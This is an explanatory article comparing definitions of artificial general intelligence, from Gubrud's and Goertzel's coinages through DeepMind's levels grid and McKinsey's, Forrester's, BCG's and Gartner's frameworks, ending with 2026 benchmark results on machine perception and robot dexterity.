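# Competing definitions of artificial general intelligence and the skills it would need

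## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with abilities about as broad as a human's. Several large companies aim to build it, and people argue constantly about how near it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement over dates to differences in definition. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to, the journalist Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions it had arrived years before, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

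AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well. For example, a chess program may beat every living player but be unable to help with a tax form. Nearly all work in the field in the 2000s was narrow. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, listed programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving.

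Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks. The researchers who first organized under the name AGI expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw nothing special about the human level. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point". People now often conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the AI has a soul.

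The term "strong AI" can cause that second confusion. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what people now call AGI. Philosophers use it as John Searle did in 1980, for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. A machine that could do every job a person does but had no inner life would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense but not in Searle's. So someone who says that strong AI is impossible may be making a claim about engineering or about consciousness. Some writers add a third meaning. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, uses "strong AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably.

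### Two coinages

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and machine intelligence would let rival states rearm so fast that each would be tempted to strike first. He had in mind AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could stand in for a human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

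*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition look more like a general theory of intelligence than it was.

The term became popular through a book, and Gubrud's paper played no part. Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to the other suggestions and to "strong AI", whose opposite, "weak AI", he thought insulted perfectly good programs. He dates the exchange to "2002 or so",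 while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001. It happened no later than 2002, because the title page of Yudkowsky's draft chapter from that year, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, announces a forthcoming book called "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) offered a definition they called loose. Under it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding, controls itself, and can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. It can also learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The definition does not mention humans. The editors had considered the label "human-level intelligence" but rejected it because people's abilities vary so much from task to task that they doubted anyone could apply a human level to a very different kind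 of machine.

The two founding definitions already set different tests, and a machine could pass either one and fail the other. Gubrud asks whether a system can take a person's place, while Goertzel and Pennachin ask whether it can learn things that nobody built into it.

For some years the term was used mainly by a small and slightly disreputable community. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated AGI as if it were a perpetual motion machine. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel recalled realising at the first workshop, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, how many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. A yearly conference followed, first held at the University of Memphis in 2008. The term was still embarrassing in August 2010, when Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg,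 stalled in mid-sentence on a San Francisco stage before saying "AGI", according to a magazine profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. In 2018 OpenAI put the term in its charter and defined it by economically valuable work.

### Breadth and depth

Musser distinguishes generality, which is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, which is how well it handles them. The word "intelligence" tends to merge the two, but a system can gain either without the other. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, and the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, which were clumsy at almost everything but could attempt a recipe, a sonnet or a sum.

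Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) turned the distinction into a grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, also from Google DeepMind. They placed the examples in the grid themselves and call the placements approximate.

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
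| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None; this would be superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" places calculator software below the rest of its grid, at level zero, "No AI". In the paper's view, most older ideas of AGI correspond to the "competent" row of the general column. The placings are three years old and don't cover current models, but the reasoning behind them still matters. The language models of 2023 already wrote short essays and simple code at a competent level. They stayed in the "emerging" row because a general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks, and they were not yet competent at most tasks, including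 mathematics.

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that the same models were already AGI, taking generality to be the main requirement. Morris and colleagues did not dispute what the models could do, but answered that generality has to come with some reliability, so a model that will try any sum but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough to count as AGI.

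An obvious weakness of the grid is that it has only two levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The criticism seems right, because a program that could do all of a law firm's work and nothing else would fit badly in either column.

Humans also fall short of full generality. Pennachin and Goertzel thought human intelligence "not all that general", since much of it serves vision, movement and social life. They noted that a person cannot even imitate a pocket calculator without long delays. "As broad as a human's" therefore means covering the particular range of abilities that people happen to have.

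### Five choices

Any definition of AGI has to settle five questions, explicitly or not, before it can be applied to a real system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human" at cognitive tasks leaves three of them unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The phrase also leaves open how much better the system must be and who is to check.

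A definition of AGI first has to settle which tasks the system must be able to do. Legg and Goertzel have described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which excludes anything that needs a body. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks for gauging success, and one of them, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, does need a body. Morris and colleagues treat physical skills as adding to a system's generality but not as necessary, though they do require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

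A definition must also set a human baseline, meaning which people the system is compared with and at what level of performance. Google DeepMind has published two different baselines. Above the "emerging" level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its English prose against people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two baselines can give very different results. Most adults cannot program, so a system that writes one working script beats the median adult at programming, though it may rank below every programmer.

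A definition also has to set a threshold, the score or condition at which a system counts as AGI. This means deciding how well the system must perform and on how many tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to say what percentage of tasks is enough. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100 percent, because individual people also have uneven abilities and are still considered generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues score ten cognitive faculties, or broad mental abilities, separately, and regard a result below the human median on any one of them as a significant weakness. A system therefore cannot make up for a poor memory with superb reasoning, as it could if the scores were averaged.

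A definition also has to specify whether it applies to a model alone or to the whole system in which the model runs. A model is a trained network that takes an input and returns an output. People use it inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, its memory and what it carries from one step to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since companies often do not disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. They admit that the same model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer on being handed a calculator. And if a test of historical knowledge allows web search, it measures the ability to search. They would partly address these problems by giving the human participants the same tools.

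A definition also has to settle who judges the system and by what test. In Turing's 1950 proposal, a person converses by text and guesses whether the other party is a machine. Morris and colleagues remark that in practice this often shows how easy people are to fool. The modern test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but once the questions are public, the answers may end up in a model's training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for unpublished questions and an outside auditor. Even without that problem, failing one ordinary human task counts against a system, while passing a benchmark shows only that nobody has yet found a task it fails. Morris and colleagues accordingly want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, though they did not build one. They would accept success in a test as enough. A definition that counts jobs actually replaced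 can't be applied until the system is deployed, and law or custom can delay deployment for reasons unrelated to what the system can do.

### One system, six tests

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can affect whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a definition uses 100 tasks, all of them desk work, and a system counts as AGI if it passes 90 per cent of them. The baseline is ordinary adults with a secondary education, and a system passes a task by beating the median adult in that group. It may use its usual tools, and its developer runs the test on published questions. Suppose one system passes 94 tasks. Each row below changes one rule and keeps the rest.

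| What changes | New rule | Tasks passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original definition | 94 of 100 | AGI |
| Tasks | 20 manual tasks join the 100 | 96 of 120 (80%) | Not AGI |
| Human baseline | People who do each task for a living | 58 of 100 | Not AGI |
| Threshold | The system must pass every task | 94 of 100 | Not AGI |
| What is judged | The model alone, without search, calculator or stored notes | 77 of 100 | Not AGI |
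| Judge and test | An outside tester with unpublished questions | 83 of 100 | Not AGI |

The system is the same throughout, and moving the threshold doesn't change even its score. Whether the test should include manual work depends on what one wants to use the term for, which no experiment can decide. But if the unpublished questions, on which the score fell from 94 to 83, are as hard as the original ones, then the original score partly measured what the system had already seen, and anyone who accepted the original definition should accept the correction.

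Aguilera Briones applied a similar test to a real claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems qualified under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency. The claim could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well have changed since.

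## How consultancies define AGI: McKinsey's seven capabilities and Forrester's four stages

Consultancies and industry analysts have written their own definitions of AGI for managers. In April 2020, McKinsey published *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* (Berruti, Nel and Whiteman, 2020), which describes AGI as AI that is "as capable of learning intellectual tasks as humans are". The primer was written for executives who kept seeing alarming headlines about AI and wondered whether to do anything. It covers how machines might reach human-level intelligence, which signs of progress to watch for, and what a company could do in the meantime.

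Their definition is about learning. Most of the detail, however, is in a list of seven capabilities that "true AGI will need to master".

### The seven capabilities and where they came from

McKinsey's seven capabilities follow, in the same order, a list of seven things that the AI of 2018 could hardly do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, had published that list two years earlier in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*. Berruti and colleagues credit Brooks for their history of the field and their measures of progress. They do not mention him in their list of capabilities, though they reuse his examples of a taped stop sign, a pocketful of keys and a dead light bulb.

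| McKinsey's capability | Why McKinsey included it | Brooks's item |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory perception | Bits of tape on a red stop sign fooled self-driving cars, and AI could not picture a caller's surroundings from the background noise | Real perception |
| Fine motor skills | Anyone can take keys out of a pocket, but few people would let a robot hand do it for them | Real manipulation |
| Natural language understanding | People pass on skills through books and videos that leave common knowledge unsaid, so AI needs common sense to follow them | Read a book |
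| Problem solving | A home robot has to notice that a bulb has blown, then replace it or call someone | Diagnose and repair stuff |
| Navigation | Robots could already map a place while moving through it, but could not reliably plan movement through imagined spaces | Relating human and robot behavior to maps |
| Creativity | An AI that improves itself has to understand its own code and find new ways to better it | Write or debug a computer program |
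| Social and emotional engagement | People must want to deal with the machine, so it has to read faces and tones of voice | Bond with humans |

Brooks's essay explains some odd features of McKinsey's list. Under "creativity," Berruti and colleagues mention pictures and music but write mostly about software, because Brooks's sixth item was programming. Brooks was answering people who feared that an AI would rewrite its own code and grow ever more intelligent. He thought AI that could understand and improve code was about as far off as anything could be, yet programming is now among the things AI does best. The household examples also come from Brooks, who imagined a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and a program that can plan a dialysis ward.

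Brooks called his seven items illustrative and wrote that plenty of other things were just as hard. Berruti and colleagues also said they were looking at "some" of the capabilities AGI would need, but they turned a sample of hard problems into a list of requirements. A list of what was hard for AI in 2018 leaves out whatever computers already did easily, such as arithmetic, even if AGI needs it. It can also include things AGI does not need. For example, taking keys out of a pocket is hardly an "intellectual task", so it is unclear why a machine without hands should fail McKinsey's one-line definition.

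### Children as yardsticks

For measuring progress, Berruti and colleagues recommended giving up on the Turing test and using four levels of ability that Brooks had taken from children. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, describes them at more length than McKinsey does:

- **The object recognition of a two-year-old.** A child who has never seen a three-legged stool can tell that it is for sitting on, and can also tell that a rock would do. One drawing of a giraffe is enough for the child to recognise giraffes from then on, whether in a photograph, as a toy or at the zoo.
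- **The language understanding of a four-year-old.** In a conversation among several people, the child knows whose turn it is and which remarks are meant for whom, and can keep hold of the context for many minutes. Four-year-olds also understand whispering, strong accents, nonsense and lies.
- **The manual dexterity of a six-year-old.** The child can tie shoelaces, get dressed, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat.
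- **The social understanding of an eight-year-old.** The child can explain their own beliefs and intentions and work out other people's. Brooks's example is the false-belief task. Someone sees a toy elephant in box A and leaves the room, and an experimenter moves the toy to box B while the child watches. The child should predict that the person will come back and look in box A.

Brooks had been using two of these for years. *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, a mid-2000s article in The Scientist, gives his goals as a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's object recognition.

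McKinsey presented Brooks's four goals as ways to measure progress, but Brooks did not want anyone to turn them into tests. He wanted well-informed people to judge an AI after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. He declined to give a formal definition, comparing the judgment to how people recognise art or pornography. He argued that exams measure people and machines differently. An examiner can infer a good deal about what else a student understands when the student passes a calculus exam, but nobody could do the same for James Slagle's program, which outperformed MIT undergraduates at freshman calculus in 1961. Brooks also expected researchers to game any competition built around his goals.

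This makes the levels hard to cheat, but also hard to use. If two well-informed judges disagree about whether a robot has a six-year-old's dexterity, Brooks gives no way to settle it. He considered all four levels crucial for AGI, so a clear failure on any of them is a reason to deny that a system is AGI. But he wrote that reaching all four would take researchers only a small part of the way, so success would leave the question open.

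### McKinsey's dates and its eighth capability

Berruti and colleagues reported that many of the most respected researchers thought AGI was decades away, and that some did not expect it this century. The latest date they cited was 2300, from Brooks. For an earlier estimate, they quoted the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who in 2017 had put the chance of human-level AI at 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040, with a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. They concluded that even a small chance of AGI within ten years was reason for executives to pay attention. They also thought a simple household robot might be helping elderly people within a decade, perhaps with a person steering it remotely at first.

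The year 2300 was an atypical expert estimate. Brooks recounts that he answered 2200 when the writer Martin Ford surveyed 18 people, which already made him an outlier, and that he later wished he had said 2300. McKinsey was still quoting 2300 four years later.

McKinsey's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), an explainer for a similar audience, put AGI "decades away, at the very least". It lists eight capabilities because McKinsey split sensory perception into visual and audio perception, both of which the 2020 entry had already covered. The more important change is under problem-solving, where the explainer adds that an AGI should learn from its surroundings and experience and adapt to new situations without explicit programming.

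McKinsey also changed its definition. AGI was now AI "with capabilities that rival those of a human", which fits the physical items on the list better than "intellectual tasks" did. McKinsey dropped Brooks's comparisons with children and brought back the Turing test, saying that an AI whose abilities nobody can distinguish from a human's will have passed it. This is true but not much help, because the test requires far less. A machine that could not see, hear, grasp anything or find its way across a room would lack half of the eight capabilities but could still pass by text.

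### McKinsey's list as a definition

Of the five things a definition has to settle, McKinsey's list settles only the tasks, and only roughly. It sets no threshold, since it requires an AGI to read "with full comprehension" and reach "human-level" creativity without explaining how to judge either. It also doesn't weight the capabilities, so a system that masters all of them except fine motor skills might be nearly AGI or not AGI at all. The human baseline shifts too. Brooks's yardsticks compare machines with small children, but by 2024 McKinsey's example of fine motor skill was performing surgery unaided. Managers who agree about everything a system can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI by McKinsey's list.

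Neither version includes memory, which Burnell and colleagues do score. An assistant could read contracts perfectly, solve problems well and be charming on the phone, but forget every client by the next morning. It would lose no marks under any of McKinsey's headings, though no employer would think it had the abilities of a person.

The absence of learning from the 2020 list is stranger, since the one-line definition is about learning. Berruti and colleagues discuss learning elsewhere as a way robots might one day develop human-like minds, but they don't include it among the seven capabilities. A system could therefore have all seven when released and be unable to acquire another. A sentence McKinsey added in 2024 partly fills this gap, though it is easy to miss because it appears in an entry about light bulbs.

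### Forrester's definition and its stages

Forrester, a research firm that sells technology analysis to businesses, tried to define AGI without comparing machines with people. Its *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?* explains that an August 2025 Forrester report, *The Quiet Roar of Artificial General Intelligence*, defines AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across domains. The software does this by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester later shortened these abilities to self-learning, collaboration and tool-building.

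Forrester wanted signs that a business leader could observe, and rejected "fuzzy comparisons to human intelligence or economic abstractions". This was a change from its earlier post, *Demystifying Artificial General Intelligence*, which had used OpenAI's work-based definition and recommended it because it let decision-makers consider tangible effects.

Forrester does not expect AGI to arrive all at once, and divides its progress into four stages.

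| Stage | Range | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | One domain, under close supervision | Carries out tasks that last days, criticises its own work and improves it |
| Independent | Related domains, with minimal oversight | Negotiates priorities and builds systems for a whole department |
| Strategic | Several domains | Runs long projects, leads work across departments, develops new knowledge and may even found businesses |
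| Superintelligent | Most intellectual work | Surpasses people; Forrester advises clients not to plan for this stage |

The last row again compares AI with people, because Forrester defines superintelligence only by that comparison. The firm expected the first stage to begin between 2026 and 2030. Knowles (2025) reported in *Forrester warns AGI is accelerating, driving urgent workforce change* that Forrester expected rapid progress partly because, by the firm's account, the complexity of the tasks AI could handle had doubled every seven months since 2019.

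### Forrester's verdict of September 2026

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* likens Huang's post to marketing but also concludes that AGI has arrived, because Astra met Forrester's criteria for the first of its four stages.

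The main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games that people can work out but on which earlier models had scored about 1 per cent. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the harness of ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, and 99.9 per cent with one that OpenAI had built to give it a better memory. Forrester took its three criteria in turn:

- **Tool-building.** The first stage requires a system to combine existing tools into more complex ones. Astra went further and wrote its own software libraries in the middle of a game, without anyone asking it to. Forrester regarded this criterion as clearly met.
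- **Self-learning.** The system has to notice gaps in its knowledge and improve what it does by using memory and self-criticism. Astra did this within a session but kept nothing afterwards, and it needed OpenAI's special harness. Forrester judged that it had only just crossed the line.
- **Collaboration.** The system has to clarify a goal by discussing it with the user. Forrester's view was that current models do this, but unreliably. They do not negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague has.

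Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria thirteen months before applying them, so it can't be accused of inventing a definition to fit Astra. Its scoring is less convincing. Forrester wrote that Astra was just over the threshold on two of the three criteria, then concluded that it met the definition, which requires all three. The first stage also requires connected tasks that last for days, and Forrester gave no evidence on that. Skill at puzzle games is some sign of an ability to learn, but it does not show that a system can work effectively in any business domain. Forrester added that the first stage had come a year earlier than anyone thought remotely possible, although 2026 was within its own forecast.

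A more basic problem is that the definition requires software to act "across domains", while the first stage requires only one domain. A system can therefore be "competent AGI" without being AGI as Forrester defines it, and critics may well call such a system narrow. That criticism is weaker for a broad domain such as accounting, which includes far more kinds of task than chess does. Forrester could also answer that Astra will attempt almost anything, even though people can rely on it only in a limited range. That is a fair defence of Astra, but the criteria as written would also admit a program built only for accounting.

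Forrester has also described AGI as "a trend, not a destination", which is hard to reconcile with its announcement that AGI is here, since an arrival implies a threshold. The threshold Forrester has set is low, but this is easy to miss because its label, "competent AGI", is also a level in the grid by Morris and colleagues. There it means matching the median skilled adult at most tasks, with no allowance for close supervision.

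### Two more firms, and no AGI yet

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reached the opposite conclusion in 2026, stating that AGI does not exist. It defined AGI, which it also called superintelligence, as technology with "virtuoso-level depth and competence across the full breadth of human capabilities". BCG argued mainly that AI's abilities are uneven. In software engineering, where BCG considers AI most advanced, AI speeds up writing and testing code but cannot yet take over judgement about the whole system or accountability for the result.

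BCG's bar for AGI is extremely high, while Forrester's is low. BCG's definition requires virtuosity at everything, so no human has general intelligence in its sense. It also has no term for a machine that is only as capable as an ordinary person.

The two firms nevertheless describe much the same systems, which excel at some work, need human oversight and do not retain what they learn on the job. They disagree mostly about what to call these systems, but the name affects their advice. Forrester tells managers to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard and see whether their plans change. BCG argues that a company cannot prepare for true AGI, which would make knowledge work obsolete, so CEOs should plan for a future in which AI's abilities stay uneven.

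Gartner, another analyst firm, also treats AGI as hypothetical. Its *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* describes a machine that can match or surpass humans across all cognitive tasks, and can learn and adapt by itself in both physical and virtual environments. This definition is less demanding than BCG's in that the machine only has to match people. But it excludes a system that can learn only in virtual environments, however capable that system is.

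### What the firms sell and what managers get

All these firms make money from companies' interest in AI. Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026) puts BCG's total revenue that year at $14.4 billion, so its AI work brought in about $3.6 billion. Advice on AI and related technology made up 40 per cent of McKinsey's revenue, according to *AI Is Coming for the Consultants. Inside McKinsey, ‘This Is Existential.’* Forrester's verdict on Astra ends with an invitation to book a guidance session. Its earlier post, which called AGI bigger than the internet, advertised two-for-one tickets to a conference where Forrester would explain AGI.

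Forrester announced that AGI was here and BCG that it did not exist, but both firms benefit if clients believe that AGI is urgent and that they need help to understand it. Their commercial interest therefore does not favour any one answer. This interest does not prove that a definition is wrong, but it is a reason to check the definition against the evidence instead of relying on the firm's name.

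These definitions can also influence the technology they describe. In *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, Pollock (2012) drew on several years of research into such firms and found that they shape whole fields of technology by naming and defining new trends, with good and bad results. Pollock and Williams call them "promissory organisations" in *The Business of Expectations* and ask, among other things, how far anyone holds them to account for what they promise. By that standard, Forrester's criteria with dates attached are better than McKinsey's list, because a reader can look up what the firm promised and argue that Astra falls short.

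Such lists can still be useful to managers, even if nobody ever agrees on what AGI is. McKinsey advised companies to track the advances that matter to their own business, to put their processes and data in order without waiting for AGI, and to favour tools that help people over tools that replace them. For tracking advances, a list of separate capabilities is more useful than a threshold for AGI, because an insurer, for example, can follow progress in language and ignore fine motor skills. Forrester's stages describe how wide a job a system can take on, how long it can work and how much supervision it needs, all of which a manager has to know before handing work over.

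Warehouse work is an example of why the separate headings help. Brooks noted in 2018 that robots could already bring shelves of goods to a worker, but a person still had to pick out and pack each item. A warehouse manager who followed navigation and dexterity separately would have known which jobs still needed people, which a single score for "progress towards AGI" would have hidden.

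## Sensory perception, fine motor skills and navigation

Sensory perception, fine motor skills and navigation are the three of McKinsey's seven capabilities that connect a machine to the physical world. AI has advanced on them at very different speeds. By late 2026 the best models answered most simple questions about a picture correctly, and driverless vehicles were in commercial service, but robot hands still often failed at tasks a six-year-old can do.

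### Perception

Perception turns raw signals, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into knowledge of what objects are present and where they are. It is hard for machines because the signals are ambiguous. A camera records different colours for a red sign in shadow than for the same sign in sunlight, and a toy car close to the lens can fill as much of the picture as a real car farther away. People resolve these ambiguities unconsciously, using what they know about how things usually look.

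In 2020, Berruti and colleagues at McKinsey gave examples of sensory perception that included a stop sign with tape on it and a phone call with traffic in the background. They attributed AI's trouble with the sign to poor colour perception, and added that vision systems could get little depth information from a single still image.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 current models see, using 544 questions that are easy for people. Of these questions, 58 per cent include an image. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants that need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of several models available in mid-2026 got it wrong and at least three out of four people solved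 the original using only pen and paper.

They were mainly interested in consistency. Each model answered every question six times, and from those answers they calculated how often it would answer each of the four questions in a group correctly four times out of four.

| Model | One answer right | Whole group right | Whole group right, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
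| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of individual answers right but averaged only 86 per cent on whole groups of sixteen, because one wrong answer fails the group. A person working alone got 91 per cent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models got on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer sixteen times, so their results do not show that people are more consistent than the models.

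Visual mistakes caused 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting (23 per cent). Visual mistakes were likely to be overrepresented because more than half of the questions have images, but other results also suggest that vision is the models' weakness. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics, while the models did the reverse. Longer reasoning hardly improved the models' performance on vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for whole groups fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

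Another test from November 2026 produced much lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 per cent, even though a question counted as solved if one of three tries was right. It had scored 96.8 per cent on Humanity's First Exam with a single answer per question. No model solved more than 27.5 per cent of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*.

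Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams chose their questions. Su and colleagues used only questions about images and removed those that models already answered easily. Kelly and colleagues included text questions, and selected their questions to be hard for models that were mostly older than the ones they later tested. The 65.6 per cent result shows that the best models still get many easy visual questions wrong, but it does not mean that they misread a third of what people show them.

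Both benchmarks have results that bear on McKinsey's stop sign example, though neither repeats it. In 16 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model made a mistake about an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. No model that Su and colleagues tested scored above 69 per cent on colour. Tape on a sign could therefore still cause a mistake, especially if someone has designed the tape to fool a particular system.

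Models have improved at judging depth. Some of the spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam involve judging from one flat picture which object is in front of another, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered every question correctly in 90 per cent of the spatial groups. A robot reaching for a cup also needs to judge how far away the cup is, which is harder than judging which object is in front.

Hearing is further behind, at least for working out where things are. Most general-purpose models process sound in mono, according to *SAVU-BENCH* (2026), and so lose the differences between channels that show where a sound comes from. People beat the best model on most of that benchmark's tasks, though not at locating things in a picture. Spatial hearing is not easy for people either, who scored 73.7 per cent on one of the tests used in *MiDashengLM-Spatial* (2026).

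Giving a model more channels does not solve the problem. In *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (2026), a specialist model with full multichannel recordings correctly answered 30 per cent of 120 spatial reasoning questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with only one channel, answered 27.5 per cent correctly, a difference of three questions.

McKinsey's phone call is probably an easier case than these. A telephone has only one channel, so a human listener cannot hear direction either and has to rely on recognising the sounds. *The World is Not Mono* (2026) found that single-channel models were strong on questions about meaning but weaker on direction and on which source was where. A model that can recognise traffic and detect that it is getting louder has most of the abilities the example requires.

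### Fine motor skills

Fine motor skill is the control of small movements, mostly of the fingers, with the right amount of force. To take keys out of a pocket, a hand has to slide into cloth that gives way, find the keys by touch, tell them from coins and pull them out without emptying the pocket. This is hard for a robot because its hand has many joints to coordinate and blocks the camera's view of whatever it is holding. Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do, because people have written billions of pages but have rarely recorded the forces at their fingertips.

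In 2020, Berruti and colleagues cited a robot hand that had learned to solve a Rubik's cube through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for those that work. They noted that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had built a cube-solving robot decades earlier. The newer robot's advance was in handling the cube, since a single hand had to hold it and turn its faces at the same time.

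Researchers now measure dexterity by counting successes over repeated trials, often only 10 to 30 per task. Success rates vary widely between tasks that look alike. *RT²C* (2026) compared eight ways of controlling a robot on ten delicate tasks. With the best method for each task, the robot picked up a blueberry in 95 per cent of trials and handled a light bulb, McKinsey's example of a household repair, in 90 per cent. No method succeeded with a bottle cap in more than 60 per cent of trials.

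Doing two things with one hand is harder still. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a robot had to hold one object while doing something else with the same hand. It succeeded in 10 of 15 trials when the second task was pushing an object, but in only 4 of 15 when it was picking up another one. Most failures happened during the second task, often because the hand dropped the object it was holding.

*FingerViP* (2026), which put cameras in a robot's fingertips, is the closest of these experiments to getting keys out of a pocket. Two of its four tasks involved taking an object out of a cabinet, once from behind a curtain and once from behind a closed door. The robot averaged 80.8 per cent over the four tasks, compared with 51.6 per cent when it had a camera on its wrist instead. But a cabinet is much roomier than a pocket, and its walls are rigid.

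The evidence for adding touch to robots is mixed so far, though touch would seem essential for finding keys. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) added touch sensors to a robot that already had wrist cameras. The robot's successes rose from 15 to 19 out of 30 on one task and stayed at 15 out of 25 on another.

The shape of the hand can matter more. *PACT* (2026) tested how well three robot hands could lift everyday objects and hold them for three seconds. The best hand succeeded in 43 of 50 trials, while one designed to grip only with its fingertips succeeded in 16. Some failures that seem to show a lack of skill are therefore due to poor hardware.

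Robots have also used keys. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, describe a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that unlocked a door and a lockbox about five times more slowly than a person. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to them that it had trained on those particular locks.

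The key was part of the company's "Robot Olympics", a set of household chores that it took from a challenge by Benjie Holson, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. The robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time across these tasks.

Rivière and Denain warn against judging robots by videos, which companies often cut and speed up. They give more weight to an unedited hour of footage of a humanoid robot from the company Figure sorting packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent. Their main concern is transfer, meaning whether a robot can handle new objects and places without much retraining. Most demonstrations do not test transfer, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume it.

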